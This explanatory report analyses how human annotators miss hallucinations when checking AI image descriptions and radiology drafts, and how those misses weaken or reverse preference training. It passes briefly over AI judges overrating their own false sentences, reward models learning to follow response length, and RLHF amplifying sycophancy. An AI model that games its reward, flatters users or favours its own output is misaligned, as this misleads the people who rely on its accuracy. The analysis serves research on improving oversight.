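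ShareGPT's descriptions averaged 8.8 sentences, more than two of them false, so an annotator checking them would often face this problem. GPT-5's averaged 4.5 sentences, with about one false sentence in every three or four descriptions. Suppose the kitchen description gets both the cup's colour and the number of lemons wrong, and the annotator notices only the colour. Missing the lemons makes no difference if they only have to say whether the description contains an error, but if they are correcting it, the wrong number stays in the corrected version.

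### Radiologists checking drafted reports

Some hospitals now use AI to draft radiology reports, which a radiologist then checks against the scan and corrects. This is nearly the same job as checking an image description, except that an expert does it.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. For each scan, the reader edited either a standard template for a normal chest or a simulated AI draft. To make the drafts, the researchers had GPT-4 insert the findings from the original reports into a template and, in half of the cases, introduce one to three errors, such as invented or omitted findings. An experienced radiologist then checked the final reports for clinically significant errors.

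| | From a template | From a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 29 | 30 |
| Significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Median time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |

The averages correspond to about 11 errors from templates and 8 from drafts, a difference that could easily be chance. Roughly 15 of the drafts contained at least one planted error, so the readers must have corrected many of these errors, unless many were too minor to count. The researchers did not publish how many planted errors the readers caught or which kinds they missed. Results for drafts with errors did not differ reliably from results for templates, but with so few reports, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

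The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, so it would have highlighted an invented nodule but not one the draft had missed. This should have made false claims easier to catch than omissions, but we can't tell whether it did without separate catch rates.

The figures for different kinds of error come from experts checking text, mostly without an image. Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions, in 100 of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 134 of the errors, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* gives the rate for less senior radiologists. The other rows in the table come from a review of earlier studies in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not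 Absence* (2026).

| Who checked | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | Mixed errors planted in reports | 89.3% |
| Attending and resident radiologists | The same errors | 80.0% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that the rest of the text gives away | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Physicians | Planted omissions and factual errors | About a quarter to a third of each |

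The range is wide because the tasks differ. A reader can catch a spelling mistake, or a report that mentions the left lung in one place and the right in another, without knowing anything about the patient, but catching most omissions requires that knowledge. In the last row, however, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so omissions aren't always harder to catch, at least in text. The physicians' rate was low for both, which shows that medical expertise doesn't guarantee a good check.

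In practice, errors in drafts may be rarer than in any of these tests. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists assessed AI reports alongside reports by other radiologists. They judged 97.4% of the AI's sentences and 97.7% of the other radiologists' sentences free of errors. At an error rate of 2.6%, the best criterion for a reader with a d′ of 2.5 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss 58% of the false sentences. Radiologists have good reason to treat misses as worse, which would lower that figure. But the 2.6% includes only errors the radiologists noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

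The most reassuring evidence comes from *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), which covered 11,980 readings with AI drafts in ordinary hospital care. Radiologists documented their findings 15.5% more efficiently, and other radiologists' ratings of the reports' accuracy did not change. But radiologists could miss many errors with little effect on those ratings. If 2.6% of a draft's sentences are false, a radiologist who corrects half of them leaves a report only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than one who corrects them all. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports evidence that radiologists go along with wrong AI ratings of mammograms, and that experience weakens this tendency but doesn't remove it.

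### Making errors less rare

If people miss errors partly because errors are rare, a project could make them more common by planting some. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. Making people respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that raised the catch rate for rare targets was interrupting the normal work with bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they moved the criterion and left d′ unchanged.

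In the GPT-5 example, a project would have to add about 274 planted false sentences to every 1,000 real ones to bring the error rate up to ShareGPT's. An annotator who adjusted fully to that rate would miss 13 of the 65 real errors instead of 28, but would wrongly mark 46 true sentences instead of 10. A radiologist's false alarm can send a healthy patient for a biopsy, but an annotator's only means that someone has to recheck a sentence. About 98 real sentences would need rechecking instead of 47, which seems worthwhile to catch 15 more errors. The annotators would also have 27% more sentences to read. Planting errors in bursts might take fewer of them, if the effect lasts through the ordinary work that follows.

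The feedback may be as valuable as the extra errors, because annotators seldom learn about their misses otherwise. It should also correct their overestimate of how much they notice.

The main alternative to planting errors is to have a second person check everything. If two annotators each missed 43% of GPT-5's false sentences independently, they would both miss only 18%. For every 1,000 sentences, a project that rechecked each one either annotator marked would miss 12 false sentences and have 19 false alarms to sort out. That is better than planting errors, but it doubles the work, and the annotators' misses are unlikely to be independent. Shekhar and colleagues' annotators tended to miss the same errors, and two people used to seeing true sentences will both be slow to object. Planting errors is still not clearly better, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting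 images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double reading is imperfect too, and *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors in reports.

Planted errors may also differ from the errors that models make. In *RadMatch*, the researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they marked to be insignificant. Researchers could also misjudge how noticeable an error is, in which case annotators would learn from the feedback to catch the wrong kinds of errors.

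Real hallucinations also tend to sound right. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image, so that the picture gave little help, and measured the probability a language model assigned to the sentence. The model assigned higher probabilities to the false sentences than to the true ones. A planted error that reads oddly, such as a purple lemon, would be easier to catch than the plausible errors models make, so annotators could do well on planted errors and still miss real ones.

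Planting the wrong mix of errors could even make annotators worse at catching some of them. If a program swaps only nouns, annotators will see many wrong objects, and wrong colours will make up a smaller share of the errors they see. The experiments with common and rare targets suggest that annotators would then miss more of the wrong colours. A project can reduce this risk by reusing sentences that a model wrote and earlier checks confirmed were false, keeping them in their original descriptions and in roughly their natural proportions. But these are only the errors that someone has already caught, so they will include too few of the errors that are hardest to spot.

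## How preference datasets against hallucination were collected

People who collect preference data rarely know which claims are false, so they ask annotators to judge a model's output and treat the judgments as correct. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, had crowd workers choose between two responses to produce the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had annotators label parts of sentences for M-HalDetect. Yu and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct false segments for RLHF-V. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, again had annotators rank responses, on a much larger scale. None of the four groups published a catch rate for its annotators.

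| Dataset | What annotators judged | Length of a response | Annotators | Training and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 pairs of responses | About 70 to 160 words in the worked examples | Crowd workers, number not given | Written instructions and worked examples |
| M-HalDetect | 16,000 descriptions | About 80 words | 10 | Training course with an 85% pass mark |
| RLHF-V | 1,400 responses | 64 words | Number not given | Four of the researchers ran the annotation |
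| MM-RLHF | Responses to 30,000 questions, giving 120,000 pairs | Not given | More than 50, with 8 experts | Regular reviews, with poor work redone |

### Choosing the response with fewer hallucinations

For LLaVA-RLHF, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an image, a conversation about it and two possible replies from the same model. They picked the reply with fewer hallucinations. If the replies tied, they picked the one that was more helpful or less incorrect.

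The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. At $15 an hour, 30 cents pays for 72 seconds of work, and the two replies in the worked examples totaled about 150 to 300 words. The art history students in Ananthram and colleagues' study took about five minutes to rank a pair of descriptions. The crowd workers had little reason to spend longer than they were paid for, though they may have done so.

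A missed error can change which reply a worker chooses. In one worked example, two replies describe a busy street. According to the explanation given to the workers, the first wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the second wrongly mentions a man with an umbrella. The second reply is therefore the correct choice, with one error to the first reply's two. A worker who overlooked the error about the vehicles would see a tie at one error each and choose whichever reply seemed more helpful. A worker who overlooked the umbrella error would still choose the second reply, and the dataset would not show the miss.

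In another example, about a cat on a couch, the recorded answer contradicts the explanation below it. The first reply is marked as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, it is wrong about the cat's paws and the second reply is accurate. The error may exist only in the published copy, but if the workers saw it too, they were learning from a wrong label. Either way, the researchers missed it, even though they knew the example well and weren't limited to a minute or so.

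### Marking false passages

Gunjal and colleagues showed annotators a photograph with four descriptions of it by InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023. The annotators labelled each passage as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, meaning interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. They could also choose "unsure" as a last resort. When the researchers converted these into labels for whole sentences, they counted "unsure" as inaccurate. This was more cautious than the approach of Saito and colleagues, who left doubtful sentences out.

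The descriptions were fairly long. Saito and colleagues counted about 14,000 sentences, averaging 18 words, in the test set's 3,200 descriptions. Each description therefore averaged about 80 words, and an annotator had about 320 words to check per photograph.

To make the work easier, Gunjal and colleagues let annotators leave some words unmarked and counted those words as accurate. They had noticed that people skipped punctuation and openings such as "The image features". The rule is sensible for those, but it means that a claim labeled accurate may have been checked properly, checked badly or not checked at all.

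The ten annotators had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. This is the closest any of the four groups came to testing for misses, but annotators can score well on accuracy while missing much of the false text. Roughly 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated. If the example tasks had the same share and the score was the percentage of text labelled correctly, someone who marked everything accurate would score 70%, and someone who caught half of the false text with no false alarms would score 85% and pass. The researchers don't describe the scoring, so the course may have been stricter. Separate scores for false and true passages would have shown how much false text the annotators caught.

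### Errors left after correction

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had a model called Muffin respond to 1,400 prompts, some from an existing training set and some written by GPT-4. Annotators saw the image, the prompt and one response, and rewrote whatever was false in the response. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists the dataset at 5,700 items, so it later grew, but the published results come from the original 1,400.

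Annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments per response. Yu and colleagues call the corrected text "factually optimal", which it would be only if the annotators had caught everything. With a catch rate of h, and counting each corrected segment as one real error, the number of errors left in a response is

errors left = 2.65 × (1 − h) / h

because the 2.65 errors that annotators found are a fraction h of all the errors that were there.

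| Catch rate (h) | Errors in the original response | Errors left after correction | Corrected responses with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 93% |

The last column assumes the leftover errors are spread randomly across responses. They would probably cluster in responses about crowded photographs, which would leave more responses fully correct. Some corrections may also have changed claims that were already true. If so, annotators found fewer than 2.65 real errors per response, and the middle columns are slightly too high.

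No one knows which row of the table applies to RLHF-V. Single annotators caught about 90% of the wrong nouns in Shekhar and colleagues' captions. But Muffin's responses were five times as long as those captions and contained several errors each, many of them about positions and numbers. However, rewriting a sentence probably makes people read it more closely than judging it does. A catch rate between 0.7 and 0.9 seems reasonable, which would mean that between a quarter and two thirds of the "correct" responses still contained an error.

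### What the mix of corrections can reveal

An error by Muffin appears among the corrections in RLHF-V only if an annotator noticed it, so a common kind of error that people often miss will look rare in the dataset.

The next table works backwards from Yu and colleagues' shares, using made-up catch rates that are high for objects and low for attributes.

| Kind of error | Share of corrections | Assumed catch rate | Share of all errors | Share of the errors left |
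|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.2% | 0.9 | 34% | 13% |
| Position | 20.3% | 0.7 | 21% | 24% |
| Number | 16.5% | 0.7 | 17% | 20% |
| Attribute | 10.0% | 0.5 | 15% | 28% |
| Action and other | 12.1% | 0.7 | 13% | 15% |

At these catch rates, attribute errors make up a tenth of the corrections but more than a quarter of the remaining errors. A developer who looked only at the corrections would conclude that wrong colours were a minor problem, even though they were the most common error in the supposedly correct text.

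For the same reason, the apparent shift from object errors to attribute errors since 2023 is somewhat doubtful. Models have probably become better at naming objects, but Saito and colleagues' annotators judged one sentence at a time, so they may have noticed more wrong colours than annotators who were rewriting a whole response. A project could separate the two explanations by planting a known number of errors of each kind, measuring the share of each that annotators catch, and dividing the number of errors annotators found of each kind by that share.

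### Ranking up to four responses at once

MM-RLHF covers nearly 30,000 questions, about 24,000 on ordinary images and the rest on videos or safety. For the image questions, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from four models that were among the best at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, gave reasons, and then ranked the responses. Eight researchers with experience of such models supervised more than 50 annotators for two months. Reviewers checked the scores in a section of the annotation software.

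Annotators spent over eight minutes on average on a question that called for a long answer. That is far more time than 30 cents would buy, but each question had four responses, so they spent about two minutes on each, including scoring, ranking and writing reasons. Ananthram and colleagues' students took 18 minutes to mark the mistakes and omissions in a single description.

Ranking several responses also multiplies the effect of a miss. Four responses with different ranks yield six preference pairs, and each response appears in three of them. If an annotator doesn't notice that one response gets the cup's colour wrong and ranks it first instead of last, that response is recorded as the preferred one in all three of its pairs.

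When all the responses were poor, Zhang and colleagues had annotators write a correct one. When several were equally good, annotators put a deliberate error into one of them, and the researchers used the altered response as the worse half of a preference pair. They could also have shown some of the altered responses to other annotators, without telling them about the change, and counted how many errors they caught. This would have produced a catch rate from material they already had, though probably an overestimate, since people are likely to plant the kinds of errors they would notice themselves.

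GPT-4o wrote part of the dataset. The annotators' reasons were short, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them before using them to train a reward model, with strict instructions not to add anything new. This reduces the risk of invented criticism, but it also means that any error an annotator left out should be absent from the longer version too.

### What the tests of success could detect

Yu and colleagues report that training on the 1,400 corrections cut Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%, based on object errors marked by people. The table shows the share of responses with each kind of error before and after training.

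| Test | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object errors, marked by people | 33.6% | 21.9% | 35% |
| Position errors, marked by people | 16.4% | 7.5% | 54% |
| Number errors, marked by people | 26.0% | 14.4% | 45% |
| Any error, marked by people | 74.7% | 55.5% | 26% |
| Object errors, by comparison with COCO labels | 50.5% | 12.2% | 76% |

The human test used 146 responses, so the headline result is a fall from 49 responses with an object error to 32. The number with an error of any kind fell by about a quarter, but more than half of the responses still contained one. The models tested date from 2023, and even GPT-4V, the strongest of them, made an error in 45.9% of its responses.

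Only part of the improvement came from the corrections. Before using them, the researchers trained Muffin on a large set of short human answers to questions about images. That step alone lowered the share of responses with any error to 65.1%, half of the total fall, and accounted for most of the fall in number errors. It did not reduce object and position errors, so the corrections account for the improvement in those.

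The human test misses much the same errors as the training data, because in both cases annotators read a response and marked what they thought was false. If people tend to overlook wrong colours, few of the corrections will fix them, the model will learn little about them, and the people who test it will overlook them again.

This can make progress look greater than it is. Suppose a model's responses contain 100 errors that are easy to notice and 50 that are hard to notice, and annotators catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If training removes half of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, the true number of errors falls by a third, from 150 to 100, but the number that annotators mark falls by 43%, from 105 to 60.

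Gunjal and colleagues' evaluation shares these blind spots even more directly, because it used the same labelling instructions as their dataset. When a reward model trained on the dataset picked the best of 64 descriptions for each of 50 new photographs, the share of false text fell from 29% to 13%. The reward model's scores also closely matched the human scores. This match is reassuring only about errors that people notice, because a reward model that had learned to miss the same errors as the annotators would match them just as well.

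The test against COCO labels is more independent. A language model lists the objects mentioned in each description, and a program compares the list with the objects that COCO's annotators recorded in the photograph. Those annotators had never seen the description, so it could not have influenced what they recorded. This test is the best evidence that RLHF-V reduced invented objects.

But the test checks only whether COCO's 80 kinds of object are present. In the kitchen description, it would check the dog, the cup and the bowl, but not the lemons, the cup's colour or the label on the jar. It also relies on COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. If the labels called a scooter a motorcycle and RLHF-V's annotators made the same mistake, the test would count it as correct.

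The 76% and 35% falls measure different things. The COCO test used 300 detailed descriptions, while most of the human test consisted of questions that Sun and colleagues had designed to make an earlier model hallucinate. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people missed many of the remaining objects, or that COCO's labels make progress look greater than it is.

A model can also do better on either test by writing less, because neither test takes marks off a description for leaving out the boiling pot. RLHF-V mentioned fewer than half as many objects per response as GPT-4V, and its rating for detailed description was slightly lower than Muffin's (75.3 compared with 79.7). Brevity can't explain the whole improvement, because the share of mentioned objects that were false also fell, from 24.5% to 7.5%.

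Yu and colleagues also used the COCO labels to test whether models invent the objects that people expect in a scene. They took the ten most common objects in kitchens, living rooms, bathrooms and streets, and compared how often models hallucinated them overall and in photographs of the matching scene. LLaVA 1.5, a widely used model at the time, hallucinated common living-room objects in 25.2% of all responses and 41.8% of those about living rooms. Across the four scenes, the average increase was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA 1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 1.7 for RLHF-V. So models tend to invent objects that suit the scene, and annotators may be most inclined to accept those objects. RLHF-V's small increase is encouraging, but the researchers give no figure for Muffin, so it isn't clear how much the corrections contributed.

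The two ranking datasets have weaker results on hallucination. Sun and colleagues built a 96-question test in which GPT-4 judged each answer against a human one. Their smaller model hallucinated on 67% of the questions before training on the preference pairs and 68% afterwards, and their larger model on 55% and 57%. Both models' average scores still rose, because the score also rewards informative answers. On the same test, the hallucination rate of Zhang and colleagues' main model stayed at 38.5% while its score rose from 3.22 to 4.08.

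Zhang and colleagues' model also improved by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points on the three versions of POPE. Gains that small are hard to interpret because Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of the test's "present" answers were wrong. MM-RLHF was meant to improve models in general, and it improved conversation and safety much more than it reduced hallucination. Missed errors may explain the flat hallucination rates, but so could the ranking format or the training method, and these results can't separate their effects.

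### Why some projects switched to AI labels

Human checking is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues note that most human-labelled datasets of this kind had fewer than 10,000 items, and that many projects use AI labels because they are cheaper and easier to collect in large numbers. Yu and colleagues planned to collect preferences from models once the models were reliable enough. Several of them then worked on RLAIF-V (2024), which replaced the human corrections with feedback from open-source models. Another project, Silkie, took its preferences from GPT-4V.

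Whether AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the information the judges have. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer to one of their 96 questions contained a hallucination. GPT-4 couldn't see the images, so it relied on a list of objects and a person's answer. When Yu and colleagues used the same questions, they decided that this information was too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people do it. Gunjal and colleagues also rejected GPT-4 as a judge, because it missed hallucinations and penalised correct descriptions when it had only captions and object locations.

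Later judges could see the images. Zhang and colleagues still found GPT-4o well below human experts at comparing responses, and gave this as a reason for paying people. However, their test of AI judges used the annotators' rankings as the correct answers. If GPT-4o detected a false claim that the annotators had missed, and ranked the other response higher because of it, the test would have counted that as a mistake. Like disagreement between two annotators, low agreement between GPT-4o and people doesn't show which judgment was wrong.

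AI judges also have blind spots. Saito and colleagues found that they were poor at noticing wrong counts and wrong directions, such as a person facing left who is described as facing right. They also tended to accept sentences near the start of a description, whether or not these were true, and scored their own writing too highly. GPT-4o, for example, gave its own false sentences higher scores than false sentences by Meta's Llama 4. A project that has a model judge its own responses, or those of a closely related model, will probably miss many of the errors that the model is most prone to make. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

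Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 supply examples for training or testing error detectors instead of preference pairs. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) provides 150,000 samples with labels on individual words or parts of words. According to Saito and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the errors into the text. The labels on these planted errors don't depend on anyone noticing them, so misses don't affect them. But like other planted errors, they may not resemble the errors models make, and any false claim already in the text would count as true.

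Saito and colleagues used their own dataset, which has real model errors and human labels, to test whether an AI detector could clean up training data. They had Llama 4 score GPT-4o's sentences and kept the top-scoring fifth. The share of false sentences fell from 8.2% to 5.0%, a useful but modest improvement given that they discarded four fifths of the text. Both percentages rely on the human labels, so they don't count any false sentence that the annotators and Llama 4 both accepted.

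## What missed errors do to a trained model

Suppose a vision-language model writes two descriptions of the kitchen photograph that differ in one word. One correctly calls the cup blue, and the other calls it red. An annotator who notices the error picks the accurate description, while one who misses it has no reason to prefer either and picks at random. How strongly such pairs discourage wrong colours depends on how many annotators notice the error and how the others choose.

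### When people who miss the error choose at random

Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use. It gives each response a score, r, and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

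Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores, or reward gap, that fits an observed share of wins (log is the natural logarithm):

r_A − r_B = log[P / (1 − P)]

A share h of annotators notice the wrong colour and pick the accurate description. The remaining 1 − h split evenly, so the accurate description wins in

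h + (1 − h)/2 = (1 + h)/2

of the comparisons, and the reward gap in its favour is

log[(1 + h) / (1 − h)]

If annotators catch 90% of wrong colours, the gap is 2.94. At a catch rate of 50% it is 1.10, and at 10% it is 0.20. As long as people who miss an error choose at random, the gap never falls below zero, so misses weaken what the model learns but don't reverse it.

Missed errors weaken the feedback unevenly. Suppose annotators catch 90% of invented objects and 10% of slightly wrong shades. If penalties for separate errors add up, the reward model will penalise one invented object about as heavily as 15 wrong shades.

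The effect on the trained model also depends on how far training lets it move from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues control this with a setting called β, and a smaller β allows more movement. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the accurate description over the false one by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.5, a model that was equally likely to write "red" and "blue" before training would afterward write "blue" 99.7% of the time if h was 0.9, 90% if h was 0.5, and 60% if h was 0.1.

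These figures assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can distinguish a blue cup from a red one. They also assume that everyone who notices the error minds it. Sun, Chen and colleagues' ratings suggest that people forgive some errors, so h should be the share of annotators who notice the error and base their choice on it.

### When the false description looks better

Like the LLaVA-RLHF workers who saw a tie, people who miss an error may pick the reply that seems more helpful rather than choose at random. That could well be the more detailed reply.

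Now suppose that one description mentions "a cup" and the other "a red cup", and the cup is blue. Annotators who notice the error still pick the plain description. Those who miss it pick the richer-looking one with probability q, which is above one half. The false description then wins in (1 − h) × q of the comparisons. It wins more often than it loses, and so earns the higher reward, whenever (1 − h) × q is more than one half, which means whenever

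h < 1 − 1/(2q)

If q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.375. The table compares this case with random choice. A negative gap means the false description gets the higher score.

| Catch rate (h) | Accurate one wins, random choice | Reward gap | Accurate one wins, q = 0.8 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.94 | 92% | 2.44 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1.73 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.10 | 60% | 0.41 |
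| 0.3 | 65% | 0.62 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 | 28% | −0.94 |

The value of 0.8 for q is invented, but the threshold doesn't depend on it very heavily. The threshold is 0.17 when q is 0.6 and 0.44 when q is 0.9. It can't exceed 0.5, so an error that at least half of annotators catch will never earn a reward in this way.

Even above the threshold, a preference for detail can encourage guessing. Suppose a model can write either "a cup" or "a red cup" and isn't certain of the colour. If the cup is red, adding the colour gains the model log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the cup is another colour, the model loses the gap in the last column. At a catch rate of 0.9, adding the colour helps on average if the model is right more than 64% of the time. At 0.5, the model must be right more than 23% of the time, and below 0.375 adding the colour always helps. Training on these preferences could therefore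 add false details to descriptions that used to be vague but correct.

Asking more annotators wouldn't fix a negative gap. When h is 0.3 and q is 0.8, the false description wins 56% of individual comparisons, 59% of majority votes among three people, and 61% among five.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar problem in text, where people who label responses tend to favour those that agree with the user. This preference becomes a reward gap, which training then amplifies. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create the gap. By the same reasoning, annotators can teach a model about the cup's colour only if the two descriptions differ on it. If both call the cup red, choosing between them gives the model no information about that error, even if the annotator notices it.

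### Errors that stay in corrected text

When an annotator corrects a description, any error they miss appears in both the original and the corrected version. Yu and colleagues argue for corrections because ranked responses also differ in wording and other ways unrelated to accuracy, and training can easily reward the wrong difference. A corrected description is about as detailed as the original, so training on the pair does little to reward extra detail.

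Yu and colleagues trained on their corrections with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). The standard DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred text and l is the rejected one. The model in training gives a text probability p, and the frozen copy gives it probability p₀. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts the reward gap between two texts into the share of comparisons a text wins. Training lowers the loss by making w more likely relative to l.

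The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the image and the words before it, so we can follow what happens to a missed error. (Models work with tokens, which are often parts of words.)

Suppose the kitchen description calls the blue cup red and later gets the number of lemons wrong, and the annotator corrects only the lemons. The original and corrected texts are identical up to the lemons, so "red" has the same probability in both and cancels out of the loss. Training on this pair therefore doesn't directly make the model more or less likely to write "red". *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation for structured records, such as lists of facts extracted from a document, but it follows from the loss and applies to descriptions too.

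After the first difference, the same words follow different text, so they no longer cancel exactly. If the description then misreads the label on the jar, and the annotator misses that too, the word "Honey" will get some training signal. But that signal depends on how the number of lemons affects the probability of "Honey", not on what is written on the jar.

Yu and colleagues wanted the corrected words to count for more than the rest. They replaced the log-probability of each text with a weighted average:

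score = (1/N) × [sum of log p over unchanged words + γ × sum of log p over corrected words]

N = number of unchanged words + γ × number of corrected words

The weight γ is greater than 1, and dividing by N stops longer texts from getting higher scores. A missed error counts as unchanged text, so it gets less weight than the errors the annotator caught.

The weighting can also cause training to slightly lower the probability of the words before a correction, whether they are true or false. If the annotator replaces "a dog" with "a folded grey blanket", N is larger for the corrected text, so each unchanged word counts slightly less there than in the original, and the words before the correction no longer cancel completely.

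A missed error in a correction mostly leaves the model unchanged. It can do more harm if the project also trains the model to imitate the preferred texts, because that would teach it to write "red cup". Rafailov and colleagues recommend this training as a first step when no suitable starting model is available.

A false alarm is worse than a missed error. If the image shows three lemons and the annotator changes "three" to "four", the preferred text contains the false claim and the rejected text contains the true one. The weighted loss then trains the model towards the false claim with the extra weight γ. This also happens when an annotator replaces a real error with a different one, though in that case the rejected text is false too.

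False alarms matter more as models improve. The invented annotator who checked 1,000 sentences at Gemini 3 Pro's error rate had 50 hits and 46 false alarms. If they rewrote every sentence they marked and turned each true one into a false one, nearly half of their corrections would teach the model something false. The real share should be much lower, because someone who has to write a replacement has to look at the image again and may find that the original was right. Strictness is still useful when someone rechecks the marked sentences, but annotators who write corrections shouldn't simply be stricter, because that is risky when their changes go straight into training.

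Even a good correction may not have the intended effect. DPO only compares the corrected text with the rejected one, and Fodeh and colleagues point out that the loss can improve while some correct words become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected text falls more. After training on a pair that corrects "red" to "blue", the model might write "red" less often but "blue" no more often than before.

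### What happens when labels are wrong at random

Most research on mistaken preference labels studies random errors. Wu, who also ran the experiment in which people failed to notice swapped choices, trained two reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 text comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of them. One model had 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the other had 2 billion.

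Wu measured the reward margin, which is the average gap between a reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses in 8,552 test pairs. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the training labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranked as people had, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong. The smaller model still scored above 61% when 30% were wrong.

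The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. If 90% of people would rank a pair the same way, the formula gives a reward gap of 2.20. Swapping 16.3% of the labels at random reduces the agreement to 77% and the gap to 1.21, a little over half its original size. But 77% is a majority, so the reward model should still rank the pair correctly and its accuracy shouldn't change.

A reward model's rankings can change even when its accuracy stays about the same. Training with 10% of the labels swapped reversed the smaller reward model's ranking of 11% of the test pairs, compared with training on the original labels. Some reversals made its rankings match people's choices and others made them differ, so overall accuracy changed little.

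Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half of the labels swapped chose no better than random, as expected, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. But its own scores for the chosen responses kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. The scores had partly come to follow response length, with a correlation of 0.39.

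Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect models trained with DPO. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, added mistakes to them, and trained a smaller model on the result to summarise posts or hold conversations. They then measured its win rate, which is how often its responses beat those from before training. As long as fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of mistakes lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

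If annotators choose at random when they miss an error, (1 − h)/2 of the labels are wrong, where h is the share of errors they catch. When they catch half of the errors, 25% of the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this much random error would do fairly limited damage.

Extra data can also make up for random mistakes. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a limit on how far a model trained on randomly flipped preferences falls short of the best possible one. When a share ε of the labels is wrong, the limit grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and it shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. If annotators catch a share h of the errors and choose at random when they miss one, that factor is 1/h. A project whose annotators catch half of the errors would need about four times as many pairs to reach the same limit as one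 whose annotators catch them all, and a project whose annotators catch a tenth would need about a hundred times as many.

Chowdhury and colleagues' method changes the DPO loss so that the mistakes cancel out on average, but it requires the mistake rate as an input. Christiano and colleagues made a simpler adjustment in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes no matter how obvious the right answer is. For the two cup descriptions, this is the same as assuming a catch rate of 0.9.

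Adjusting for a single assumed rate of random answers doesn't help much when the real rate varies. If annotators catch only 10% of wrong shades, an adjustment for 10% random answers raises the reward gap from 0.20 to 0.22. A project that had planted errors to measure the catch rate h for each kind could adjust for each one separately. It would also have to know which kind of error separated the two responses in each pair.

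### Why misses are not random mistakes

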